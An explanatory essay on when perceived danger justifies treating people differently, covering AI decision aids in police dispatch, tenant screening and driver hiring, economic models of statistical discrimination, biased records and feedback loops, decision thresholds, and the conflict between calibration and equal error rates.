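# When an AI should treat perceived danger as a legitimate reason for differential treatment

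## What it means to treat someone differently because of danger

Differential treatment on grounds of danger means treating one person or group less favourably than another because they seem more likely to cause harm. For example, a landlord might turn down an applicant with a criminal record, or a trucking company might pass over a driver with several speeding convictions. Software now contributes to many such choices as a *decision aid*, which is a system that scores, ranks or advises on how to treat a person, whether a human or a program then acts on the advice. One example is tenant-screening software that gives a landlord a score for each applicant. The problem is to distinguish sound judgements of danger from prejudice put in the language of safety, because both can produce the same output.

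Treating people differently requires a good reason, even when the same rule is applied every time. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The coach may do this consistently, but shoe colour does nothing to win races. People expect better reasons from an employer or a lender, even a private one, because the decisions matter so much. Danger is often a good reason, but the decision-maker needs grounds for believing it exists.

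### Three cases

American police forces have begun to use AI on emergency calls. In Fairfax County, Virginia, software transcribes 911 calls as they come in, picks out certain kinds of incident and alerts a police centre that can launch a drone, but dispatchers still decide whom to send (Fairfax County Police Department, *Real Time Crime Center Expands AI-Powered Emergency Response Capabilities*, 2026). San Diego's system answers the non-emergency line, sorts calls by type and suggests questions for dispatchers to ask (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

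A system that sets the police priority of a call goes a step further. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated calls in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They gave eleven large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, a call transcript and asked for one of five priority levels. OMEGA, the lowest, needs no officer. ALPHA is routine follow-up, BRAVO covers past crimes and possible dangers nobody has witnessed, DELTA means a crime in progress or just over, and ECHO is for rare emergencies that need specialist personnel. In one call, a man leaves a backpack in a subway station and walks quickly away. In another, the caller has just got home after a stranger followed them for several blocks. The researchers varied a single detail, such as whether the man with the backpack wore Islamic dress. They found that such details affected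 the assigned priority almost only when the rest of the call left the right level unclear, as in these two examples.

Raising a call's priority sends armed officers sooner towards a man who may only have forgotten his bag, but lowering it leaves a frightened caller waiting longer.

CrimSAFE, a tenant-screening product from CoreLogic, searches criminal records and reports those that match the landlord's criteria for the type of offence, its severity, and how far back to look (up to ninety-nine years for a conviction and seven for a charge alone). In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, describes one family's case. In April 2016, Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a traumatic brain injury, could live with her. The on-site manager saw only the words "Record(s)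 Found", and the management company, WinnResidential, refused him. Arroyo did not learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. She got the charge dismissed, and WinnResidential let Mikhail move in in June 2017, more than a year after refusing him.

Apparently no one in this case judged Mikhail to be dangerous. WinnResidential said that it did not know the facts behind the finding and that it trusted CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic supplied the report but did not choose the criteria or make the decision, and the court held that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal.

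Other screening products give each applicant a single score. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black applicants who paid part of their rent with housing vouchers, sued the company SafeRent over refusals that they blamed on its score, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* (2023). The danger in that case is mostly unpaid rent. SafeRent also argued that it only scored people and left the choice to landlords, but in this case the judge let the claims go ahead, Fortune (2024) reported. In a later settlement, the company agreed, among other things, to leave the score off its reports on applicants who use vouchers. The product is a decision aid in the sense used here, whoever acts last, and whether the judgement of danger was a good one still matters when two companies can each blame the other.

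The remaining case is hiring for a job in which a mistake can kill. Barkho's *AI can flag high-risk motorists before getting on the road, scientists say* describes a model that researchers at the University of Sharjah built to screen taxi and fleet drivers before companies hire them. Participants filled in a personality questionnaire and then drove in a simulation of Dubai's traffic while sensors recorded their heart rate and eye movements. The model sorted them into low risk and high risk. Its best predictors were gaze distraction, sensation seeking, conscientiousness and gender. The model learned to predict accidents in the simulator, so its accuracy on real roads is an open question.

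### One output, four sources

Suppose a haulage firm's hiring tool rates an applicant "higher risk". That rating can be based on at least four different things, which an American study of truck drivers helps to separate. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Commercial Driver Safety Risk Factors* (2020) reports on the crashes and convictions of more than 21,000 drivers, nearly all of them recruits to a single large carrier, over periods of up to three years.

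The output may rest on the applicant's conduct, such as a speeding offence or other moving violation in the past three years. Drivers who reported one were 58% more likely to have a crash that reached the national database, and the figure was still 26% when the researchers considered many variables together. This is also a generalisation, since most people with a speeding conviction will not crash next year, but it is based on something the applicant did.

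The applicant may instead be 25. Drivers aged 20 to 33 had more crashes and convictions than those aged 52 and over, so here the aid relies on an accurate group average. But that difference may partly reflect experience, since older drivers had mostly been driving trucks for longer. Age and experience were so closely correlated that the researchers left experience out of their models. A firm that marks down young applicants may be worried about beginners, in which case it could ask how long the applicant has been driving trucks.

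The third possibility is a false group average. Suppose the applicant takes medication for high blood pressure, and the aid's designer assumed that people with such conditions are dangerous drivers. The study found that drivers treated for high blood pressure, diabetes or sleep apnoea (a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep) were generally no riskier than drivers without the condition, and in some age groups they did better. Where risk was higher, the driver was usually untreated or undiagnosed. There were exceptions. Drivers with treated diabetes had more convictions for moving violations in one comparison, and drivers with psychiatric conditions, a category that combined anxiety and depression with many others, had more crashes even under treatment. Still, it is false that treated drivers with the first three conditions crash more, and a blanket rule would shut them out.

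Finally, a claim of danger can be a cover for dislike. Suppose a recruiter does not want to work with people of the applicant's religion and types "safety concern" into the file. Crash statistics would not change the recruiter's mind, because the decision was not based on a belief about crashes. Software can reproduce this dislike without having any of its own. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes programs that apply written rules, as CrimSAFE does with the landlord's criteria, from programs that learn to imitate past human judgements and from programs that learn to predict an outcome, as the Sharjah model does. If the haulage firm trains its aid to imitate the recruiter's old ratings, the aid will turn the recruiter's dislike into a risk score that looks like a finding.

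Economists call worse treatment *taste-based discrimination* when it comes from dislike and not from a belief about risk or ability; the recruiter's note is an example. *Statistical discrimination* is using a group's average to judge a member about whom little else is known, as when a firm marks down a 25-year-old for being young. If the belief about the average is false, as with the blood-pressure patient, it is *inaccurate statistical discrimination*. In practice, the most important difference between dislike and belief is that evidence should be able to change a belief but can do little about a dislike. Real decision-makers mix the two, and someone who dislikes a group will often be quick to believe bad statistics about it.

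### Groups, errors and proxies

Anti-discrimination law restricts distinctions based on certain traits, such as race, sex, religion, age or disability, which are called *protected characteristics*. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). His claims are still allegations, but a federal judge has refused to dismiss them, as Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).

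US lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is discrimination by intent or by explicit rule, such as a fleet's policy of not hiring women. *Disparate impact* is discrimination through the unequal effect of a neutral rule, which is what the SafeRent plaintiffs alleged. They argued that the score counted credit history and debts unrelated to renting, which weigh more heavily on Black and Hispanic applicants, and ignored the vouchers that made rent more likely to be paid. If they were right, credit history would also be a *proxy*, a neutral-looking variable that carries information about a protected characteristic. A program that isn't given an applicant's race can still pick up some information about it from the applicant's debts.

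The remaining terms concern how often a judgement of danger is right. A *base rate* is how common an outcome is in a population, before anything is known about the individual. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) examines predictions of reoffending for 4,020 people, of whom 652 reoffended within two years, a base rate of about 16%. The system had flagged 1,107 people as likely to reoffend, and 346 of them did. The other 761 were *false positives*, meaning harmless people whom a system flags as dangerous. A careful driver whom a hiring aid rejects as a crash risk is another example. False positives accumulate easily when an outcome is uncommon, and here they made up more than two in three flags. The system's overall accuracy was 73%, whereas flagging nobody would have been right about 84% of the time. Flagging nobody would also have caught nobody, so this comparison does not settle whether the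 system was worth having.

*Calibration* is the match between stated risk and observed frequency. If a hiring aid gives 200 applicants a 10% chance of a crash within the year, about 20 of them should crash. A tool can be well calibrated for one group and badly calibrated for another. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives an invented parole example in which the algorithm predicts success for half of the women, and half of the women do succeed. It predicts success for 47% of the men, well above the share who succeed, so a parole board would have reason to discount good forecasts for men. Comparing overall rates is only a crude check of calibration, but it is enough to show the difference between the groups here.

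A fair tool generally can't give every group the same distribution of risk scores. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the average of a group's true risks is the group's base rate. Two groups with different base rates must therefore have different distributions of risk, whatever variables go into the calculation. So if a tool flags more people in one group, that alone doesn't show that the tool is prejudiced or that it is accurate.

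### Two rules that do not work

A rule against ever distinguishing between groups would be simple, but following it would sometimes be a mistake. Part of its appeal comes from the word "discriminate", which can mean either to tell apart or to do so unjustly. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) complain in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that work on fair machine learning often conflates the two meanings. They give a counterexample to the rule from US employment law. A clothing store that forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads may apply that policy to an interviewee's baseball cap, but it must treat a hijab differently because employers have to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. An adviser, human or machine, who treats the two alike makes a mistake that harms the Muslim applicant. This example does not involve danger, though the law also makes some exceptions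 on safety grounds.

The other candidate is to use any statistic that helps predict danger. Gender is among the best predictors in the Sharjah model. If men turn out to be the riskier drivers, a male applicant who kept his eyes on the road throughout the simulated drive and scored high on conscientiousness would still be rated a higher risk because he is a man. The average for men might be accurate, and including it might even improve the predictions a little. But the applicant can't change it, and the company already has much better evidence about how he drives. Someone who follows this rule never considers whether a small gain in accuracy is worth holding his sex against him.

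The decider then has several tasks, in roughly this order. The first is to check whether the belief about danger is true. The second is to decide how much risk justifies the proposed action, since evidence that warrants a second interview may not warrant a refusal. The decider then has to settle whether a true generalisation may count against this particular person, and apply the legal tests for excluding people on safety grounds. The next task is to check whether neutral criteria disadvantage one group more than others and, where money is involved, whether prices may vary with risk. If a language model does any of the judging, the decider also has to find out how it responds to signs of danger and to group cues, train it to tell justified distinctions from unjustified ones, and audit the resulting system.

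## Checking whether the belief about danger is true

A belief about a group matters most when the decider knows little about the person. In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps expressed this as a formula for employers estimating a worker's productivity. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) gives a version that works just as well for risk.

Suppose a haulage firm wants to know how risky an applicant is. People in the applicant's group vary in their true risk around an average, m. The firm cannot observe true risk, but it has a signal, s, such as a score on a road test, which equals the person's true risk plus a random error. (Both vary along the familiar bell curve.) When someone scores above the group's average, some of the excess is real and some is bad luck on the day. On average, the real share is

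γ = variance of true risk ÷ (variance of true risk + variance of the error)

where variance measures how widely something varies. γ is the signal's reliability, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. The firm's best estimate starts at the group average and moves towards the signal by that share:

expected risk = m + γ × (s − m) = (1 − γ) × m + γ × s

For example, two applicants might both score 6 on the road test, one from a group with an average risk of 2 and the other from a group with an average of 4. If the test is poor, with γ = 0.3, their estimated risks are 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6. The firm rates the second applicant 1.4 points riskier only because of their group. If the test is good, with γ = 0.8, the estimates are 5.2 and 5.6, and the gap falls to 0.4. The gap is always (1 − γ) times the difference between the group averages, so a firm that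 improves its road test will rely less on group membership even without being told to.

By the same calculation, if the firm believes that a group averages 4 when the true average is 2, it overrates every member by 1.4 points with the poor test and by 0.4 with the good one.

Two groups with the same average can still be treated differently if the firm has worse evidence about one of them. Say both groups average 4 and a careful driver in each scores 1. The estimate is 1.6 for the driver whose group has a γ of 0.8, but 3.1 for the driver whose group has a γ of 0.3, so the second driver gets much less credit for being careful. A reckless driver from the second group benefits, because their estimate is also pulled toward the average. Fang and Moro mention language barriers as a possible reason employers read one group's signals less well. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain pointed out in 1977 that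 an employer who dislikes uncertainty will also rate that whole group lower.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Phelps took the difference between groups as given. In 1973 Kenneth Arrow asked how such a difference could arise between groups that start out identical, and answered that employers' beliefs might be enough to create it.

In Arrow's model, a firm has skilled and unskilled jobs and must pay to find out whether a worker has the skill. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 and each check costs 10. If firms expect half of northerners to have the skill, they expect to make two checks, costing 20, for each skilled northerner they find, and competition between firms sets the skilled wage at 80. If they expect only a fifth of southerners to have it, they expect to make five checks, costing 50, and skilled southerners earn 50. Workers then decide whether to train. With an unskilled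 wage of 30, training is worth 50 to a northerner and 20 to a southerner. Suppose also that in both groups, half of the people can train for less than 50 and a fifth can train for less than 20. Then half of the northerners and a fifth of the southerners will train, as the firms expected.

Fang and Moro point out that an unskilled worker who takes a skilled job in Arrow's model ends up with no wage, so it is hard to see why anyone would take the risk. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, avoid this problem by fixing the wages and letting employers choose only whom to put in the better job. Their example is a test whose result can be pass, fail or unclear.

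Their example also works for truck drivers, here with invented numbers. A trained driver passes the firm's road test 40% of the time and gets an unclear result the other 60%. An untrained driver fails 80% of the time and gets an unclear result the other 20%. The firm gains one unit of profit from hiring a trained driver and loses two from hiring an untrained one, so it will hire a driver with an unclear result only if the odds are better than two to one that the driver has trained.

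Firms believe that 60% of northerners and 30% of southerners have trained. If they are right, 82% of northerners with an unclear result are trained, compared with 56% of southerners with the same result. The firms therefore hire these northerners and turn these southerners away.

Drivers know this before they decide whether to train. Suppose the job is worth $7,500 to a driver, and the cost of training is spread evenly between $0 and $10,000 in both groups. A northerner who trains is sure of the job, and one who doesn't still has a 20% chance, so training is worth 80% of $7,500, or $6,000. The 60% of northerners who can train for less than that do. A southerner who trains gets the job only by passing outright, which happens 40% of the time, and one who doesn't train never gets it. Training is therefore worth 40% of $7,500, or $3,000, to southerners, and 30% of them train. When the firms look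 at their records, they find they were right about both groups.

Someone who checked the firms' belief against those records would also conclude, correctly, that it is accurate. But it would be a mistake to infer that southerners are naturally worse drivers, because the two groups differ only in how firms treat them. No single firm can fix this by treating southerners more kindly, because drivers decide whether to train before they know which firm they will deal with.

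Forcing firms to hire from both groups at the same rate might help. Coate and Loury found that such a rule gets rid of the stereotype under some conditions, but that under others firms comply by giving the better job to people who failed the test, which weakens the reason to train. In this example, if southerners are fewer than about 18% of all drivers, firms end up hiring a third of the southerners who fail, and 40% of southerners train. That is better than 30% but well short of the northerners' 60%, and hiring people who failed puts some untrained drivers on the road.

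These models show that such a trap is possible, but not that any particular group difference arose this way. They fit dangers that depend on people's choices, such as whether to train, better than dangers that depend on things people can't choose, such as age. Even an accurate group average may partly reflect how decision-makers have treated the group. In that case, the average can change if they treat the group differently.

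### When the belief is false

In all of these models, employers are right about the averages. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, study what happens when they are wrong, a possibility economists had mostly ignored. Of 105 empirical papers on discrimination the researchers reviewed, 49 tried to distinguish dislike from statistical reasoning, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

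A false belief can produce the same decisions as a true one, or as dislike. Suppose two recruiters, Ruth and Paul, use a road test with γ = 0.5, on which a higher score means more risk. Ruth believes that southerners average 4 and northerners 2, and she refuses anyone whose expected risk is above 5. She therefore refuses southerners who score above 6 and northerners who score above 8. Paul believes that both groups average 2, but he dislikes southerners and refuses them when their expected risk is above 4, while allowing northerners up to 5. His cut-offs are also 6 and 8, so he and Ruth make the same decision about every applicant.

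Bohren and colleagues prove that any pattern of discrimination could come from dislike alone, belief alone, or endless combinations of the two. So a matched-pair test can show that a recruiter treats two groups differently, but not why.

A researcher can't tell a recruiter's motive from the true averages alone. If both groups really average 2, Ruth is wrong, and the researcher can rule out accurate belief as the explanation. But a researcher who assumes that recruiters know the true averages will conclude that Ruth is prejudiced, when she is only misinformed. If the averages are 4 and 2, the same researcher will clear both recruiters of prejudice, although Paul has never heard of the difference and is acting on dislike.

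Asking people what they believe helps distinguish prejudice from mistaken belief. Bohren and colleagues did this in an online hiring experiment. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions, then showed profiles of these workers to 577 employers, who stated the most they would pay to hire each one. The profiles gave nationality, sex, age and trivia such as a favourite film, but no test results. Employers offered Indian workers 2.14 cents more on average, about 7%, although the Americans had scored 0.65 questions higher. When asked, the employers said they thought the Indian workers had scored 2.72 questions higher, which is more than enough to explain the pay gap. Without that answer, the usual reasoning would have treated the gap as evidence of prejudice against Americans.

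The researchers then told the employers the true averages and had them make ten more offers. The premium for Indian workers fell by about half. This is what one would expect if most of the employers had been mistaken, because someone who used the belief only as cover for dislike would have had no reason to change. But hiring someone to do maths quizzes for cents is very different from deciding whether to let a stranger drive a forty-ton truck. The researchers also did not ask about beliefs again after giving the information, so it isn't clear why the premium fell by only about half. Still, the method is easy to copy. A firm can ask its recruiters, or the people who designed its scoring tool, to write down the crash rates they assume for each group, and then compare these with real figures.

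Another option is to leave the false belief alone and collect better evidence about individuals, which Phelps's formula suggests will shrink the belief's effect. *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) finds that this is only partly true. Better evidence does reduce the weight of the false belief, which helps a group that employers underrate and hurts one that they overrate. But better evidence can also widen the gap between two equally skilled groups, even though perfect evidence would close it.

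An example that applies their model to risk instead of pay shows how. In two groups of drivers, southerners and northerners, 10% are dangerous, but a firm believes the figure is 2% for southerners and 1% for northerners. With no individual evidence, its estimates differ by one percentage point. The firm then starts using a test that is right 90% of the time for dangerous and safe drivers alike. Its average estimate rises to about 3.0% for southerners and 1.6% for northerners, so the gap grows to 1.4 points even though the groups are equally dangerous. Firms should usually still collect better evidence, but they should also correct the figures they started from.

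### Small differences that grow into stereotypes

People make systematic errors about groups. In *Stereotypes* (2016), Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues argue that many stereotypes begin with a real difference, which people then exaggerate. On their account, people associate a group with the traits that are more common in it than in some comparison group, even if those traits are rare in both. They measure this by dividing a trait's frequency in the group by its frequency in the comparison group. Floridians, for example, have a reputation for being old. Only about 17% of them are over 65, and the most common age bracket is 19 to 44. Florida's age distribution is close to that of the whole country, but it differs most in the share of people over 65.

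Beliefs about danger seem especially prone to this. Bordalo and colleagues find that stereotypes mislead most when two groups are similar overall and differ mainly in something unlikely, and serious harm is usually unlikely. Suppose 3% of southern drivers and 1% of northern drivers crash in a given year. People will remember southerners for crashing because it is three times as common among them, even though 97% of southerners and 99% of northerners do not crash.

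How dangerous something seems can also depend on what it is compared with. In a laboratory experiment, people saw a set of mundane objects alongside a second set, and changing only the second set shifted what they believed about the first. A neighbourhood with a middling crime rate may seem dangerous to someone who has just looked at figures for a very safe one.

Not every stereotype is an exaggeration, though. According to the studies that Bordalo and colleagues review, beliefs about race and gender are often roughly accurate but sometimes overstate or understate real differences, while beliefs about age and politics more often overstate them. Accuracy varies, so someone has to look up the figures in each case.

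### How records of danger mislead

Looking up the figures is harder for danger than for, say, age, because the records often measure something else.

A tool meant to predict crime, for example, is usually trained on arrests, because nobody has a list of all the crimes people commit. Suppose that 10% of people in each of two districts commit an offence in a year, and police catch 20% of the offenders in one district and 40% in the other. The arrest rates will be 2% and 4%. A tool trained on these arrests will rate residents of the more heavily policed district twice as risky, and it will pass a calibration check, because the check also uses arrests.

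Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security, partly because of this substitution. Amnesty also objects that governments train such tools on whatever administrative data they already have, instead of collecting data suited to the question. Both criticisms seem right to me about crime, but they have less force where the harm is easier to count, as with a serious truck crash or a missed rent payment.

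Even an individual's record can have this problem. A speeding conviction reflects both what the driver did and what a police officer chose to write down. Bohren and colleagues cite research which found that officers were more likely to reduce the recorded speed for a white driver than for a minority driver. If a firm counts only serious speeding offences, two drivers who went equally fast may have different records.

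Outcome records also leave out what people who were detained or rejected would have done. A court can find out whether a defendant it released went on to offend, but not whether a defendant it kept in jail would have, and a landlord never learns whether a rejected applicant would have paid the rent. These gaps can make a comparison between groups misleading. Suppose a firm is hiring drivers, and among both northern and southern applicants, half have clean records and a 2% chance of crashing, and half have a past conviction and a 6% chance. Both groups average 4%. If the firm distrusts southerners and hires only those with clean records, but hires northerners of both kinds, its figures will correctly show that its southern drivers crash half as often as its northern ones, even though southern and northern applicants are equally risky on average.

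If the firm had refused all southerners, it would have no figures on them and would never see evidence that could change its mind. Bohren and colleagues call this a learning trap. They add that an employer can start with fair beliefs about two populations and still go wrong by failing to realise that the members of one group who apply are better than average. The study of American truck drivers described earlier has a mild form of the same limitation. It followed mostly people whom a carrier had already recruited, so its reassuring results on treated high blood pressure may not hold for everyone with the condition who might apply.

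One remedy is to accept some people the firm would normally refuse and see how they do. Coate and Loury similarly suggest that an employer can vary its promotion standards to see whether they have produced the difference it observes. With trucks, the firm would want to start with supervised driving or short routes, so that it can learn about crashes without causing many.

Policing can reinforce a false belief about where crime is higher, because patrols produce the records used to choose where the next patrols go. Suppose two districts, Eastside and Westside, have the same amount of crime, and a patrol car finds ten offences a month wherever it goes. By chance, the old records list 11 offences in Eastside and 10 in Westside. Each month, a program sends the car to the district with more recorded crime, so the car always goes to Eastside and finds ten more offences there. After a year, the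 records list 131 offences in Eastside and still 10 in Westside. Anyone who used these records to check whether the patrols were in the right place would see about thirteen times as many offences in Eastside, even though both districts have the same amount of crime.

Ensign and Friedler (2017) prove in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that loops of this kind occur in a mathematical model of such a program, where police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. They also find that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but do not remove it. In the example, if residents of each district report five offences a month, the totals after a year are 191 and 70, which brings the ratio down to less than three to one, though it should be one to one.

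Ensign and Friedler propose changing the program's input so that it can learn the true rate. In the simple case here, it would be enough to divide the number of offences police find by the time they spend looking. Eastside's rate would then be ten offences per month of patrol, while Westside would have no rate because police haven't patrolled it. A single month's patrol there would also give a rate of ten.

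### Checks on a claimed group difference

Suppose, then, that someone tells the haulage firm that young drivers are more dangerous and wants its hiring tool to take account of this.

The firm should first ask where the claim comes from. It needs to know whether the data cover crashes or only convictions, and which drivers they include. It should also ask who is missing from the data, such as applicants whom carriers turned away, and whether anyone looked harder at young drivers than at older ones. If nobody can name a source for the claim, the tool should use the same average for both groups until someone finds a source.

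The age of the data also matters. Bordalo and colleagues mention that Americans stereotyped Jews as uneducated at the start of the twentieth century and as high achievers at the start of the twenty-first. Crash rates can change much faster than that stereotype did. If carriers have started training recruits for longer since the figures were collected, the figures describe a different workforce.

The firm should next check how large the difference is in absolute terms. "Twice as likely to crash" could mean 4% against 2%, or 0.04% against 0.02%. The firm should also find out how many people the figure is based on, because with a hundred drivers in each group, four crashes against two could easily be chance. And it should compare drivers who are otherwise similar. In the truck-driver study, the extra risk associated with a past moving violation shrank by more than half once the researchers took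 other variables into account.

Two groups can also differ in average risk and still overlap a great deal. In the earlier example, the groups had average risks of 2 and 4. If true risk within each group has a standard deviation of 2, about two-thirds of members fall within two points of their group's average. When the firm compares one randomly chosen person from each group, a rule that always prefers the group with the lower average will then pick the riskier person about 24% of the time.

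Finally, the firm should consider what it could learn about the applicant directly. It can ask a 25-year-old about their experience, look up their record and give them a road test. If that evidence has a reliability of 0.8, the estimated gap will shrink to one-fifth of what the age figures suggested.

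## Deciding how much risk justifies which action

How to respond to a risk depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on how likely the danger is. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) gives the example of a mother who finds a live bat in her house. The doctor thinks it unlikely that the bat bit her baby, and unlikely that it had rabies, but recommends rabies shots anyway because the disease is fatal without prompt treatment. In another example, a juror is 75% confident that John punched Bill. On the same evidence, the juror should find John liable if Bill is suing him but acquit him if the state is prosecuting him, because a wrongful conviction is a much worse mistake than a wrongful award of damages.

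### The threshold rule

A decision-maker can err by acting against a harmless person (a false positive) or by leaving alone someone who goes on to do harm (a missed harm). Let F be the severity of a false positive, M the severity of a missed harm, and p the probability that the person will do harm.

Expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × F

Expected cost of not acting = p × M

Acting costs less when (1 − p) × F < p × M, that is, when **p > F ÷ (F + M)**

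The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly the standard in a civil trial. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

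M is easy to overstate, because acting usually causes some loss even when it is the right decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel work through this for pretrial detention in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Suppose preventing a crime is worth two units and detaining someone loses one. Failing to detain a person who would commit that crime then loses two units but saves one, so M is 1 and the threshold is 50%, not 33%. When an action causes the same loss whoever it is used on, the threshold simplifies to that loss divided by the harm the action would prevent.

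The calculation should also include losses to other people. Suppose a bad tenant would cost a landlord ten times as much as turning an applicant away. A landlord who counts only their own losses will refuse anyone with a risk above 10%. But the applicant loses a home, and if that loss is four times what the landlord loses by refusing, the total loss from a refusal is five times the landlord's share and the threshold rises to 50%.

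No statistic can supply these ratios. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to flag a future reoffender is 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Those ratios imply thresholds of about 28% and 6%. A company that sells a tool with a built-in cut-off for "high risk" has chosen a ratio for its customers, whether or not it has told them.

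### When the harm is rare

Suppose a housing association has a tool that flags tenants who will seriously injure a neighbour in the coming year. About 1% of tenants will. The tool flags 80% of those tenants (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90% of the rest (its *specificity*). Among 10,000 tenants, it flags 80 of the 100 who are dangerous and 990 of the 9,900 who are not. So only 80 of the 1,070 flagged tenants, or 7.5%, are dangerous, although someone who heard that the tool "catches 80% of violent tenants" might guess a figure closer to 80%.

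In a second group of 10,000, the base rate is twice as high. The tool flags 160 of the 200 dangerous tenants and 980 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so 14% of flagged tenants are dangerous. The other 86% are harmless, even though it is true that this group is twice as dangerous.

The association is considering two responses to a flag: a minor check, such as a phone call to ask about a reported incident, and eviction. If missing a harm is 20 times as bad as making a needless call, the call is justified when the probability of harm is above 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. If missing a harm is three times as bad as a wrongful eviction, eviction is justified when the probability is above 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. In both groups, the probability of harm after a flag is between these thresholds, so the flag justifies a call but not eviction.

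Adding up the mistakes in the first group gives the same answer. Evicting everyone the tool flags would avoid 80 missed harms, which are together as bad as 240 wrongful evictions, but it would cause 990 wrongful evictions. Phoning everyone flagged would mean 990 needless calls, but the harms avoided would be as bad as 1,600 needless calls. For a flag to justify eviction in this group, the tool's specificity would have to rise from 90% to almost 98%.

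With a threshold of 10%, which falls between the two groups' figures, the same flag would justify an action against members of only one group. The next section covers whether group membership should be allowed to make this difference and who should bear the harm from errors.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The housing tool misses 20% of dangerous tenants and flags 10% of harmless ones in both groups. But a flagged tenant has a 7.5% chance of being dangerous in one group and a 14% chance in the other. A designer could try to make those chances equal, but then the error rates would differ between the groups.

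Chouldechova shows why with an equation. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are dangerous, and the *miss rate* is the share of dangerous people the tool does not flag.

false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a different tool has a precision of 50% and a miss rate of 20% in two groups whose base rates are 10% and 20%. Its false-positive rates are then 8.9% and 20%. Among 1,000 people in the group with the lower base rate, the tool catches 80 of 100 dangerous people and wrongly flags 80 of 900 harmless ones. Among 1,000 people in the other group, it catches 160 of 200 and wrongly flags 160 of 800. The second group has more dangerous people to catch, so the tool flags more people there. Half of those flags are wrong, and the wrong ones are spread over fewer harmless people.

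Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Harmless people have the same average score in each group.
- People who go on to do harm have the same average score in each group.

All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. They can come close to holding together only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with an experienced human judge would not avoid the conflict.

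The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be rearrested. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white ones. The tool's defenders replied that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims were right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, so a tool whose scores were equally predictive for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

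Closing such a gap while keeping precision equal can mean missing more true cases. In the example with base rates of 10% and 20%, keeping precision at 50% while lowering the second group's false-positive rate to 8.9% would raise its miss rate from 20% to 64%. For COMPAS, Chouldechova estimates that a similar change would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to let precision differ between groups, as it does with the housing tool.

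### Which measure matters

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that unequal false-positive rates are not unfair in themselves. Long imagines a teacher who marks papers from two class sections, and whose B grades are right 80% of the time in both. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrongly. So 10% of the A-quality papers in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2. A student in section 2 who wrongly got a B might complain that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long agrees that he can complain about the mistake, but not that the teacher was unfair to his section, because the teacher would have marked the same paper by the same standard in section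 1.

Long also points out that when base rates differ, equalising false-positive rates means using different thresholds for people with the same risk. If courts gave high-risk defendants cash grants instead of jailing them, equalising false-positive rates would require Black defendants to have a higher risk of rearrest than white defendants to get the money.

Poor calibration, by contrast, can hide a double standard. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants. A judge who detains everyone with an 8 is then unknowingly using a lower risk threshold for Black defendants.

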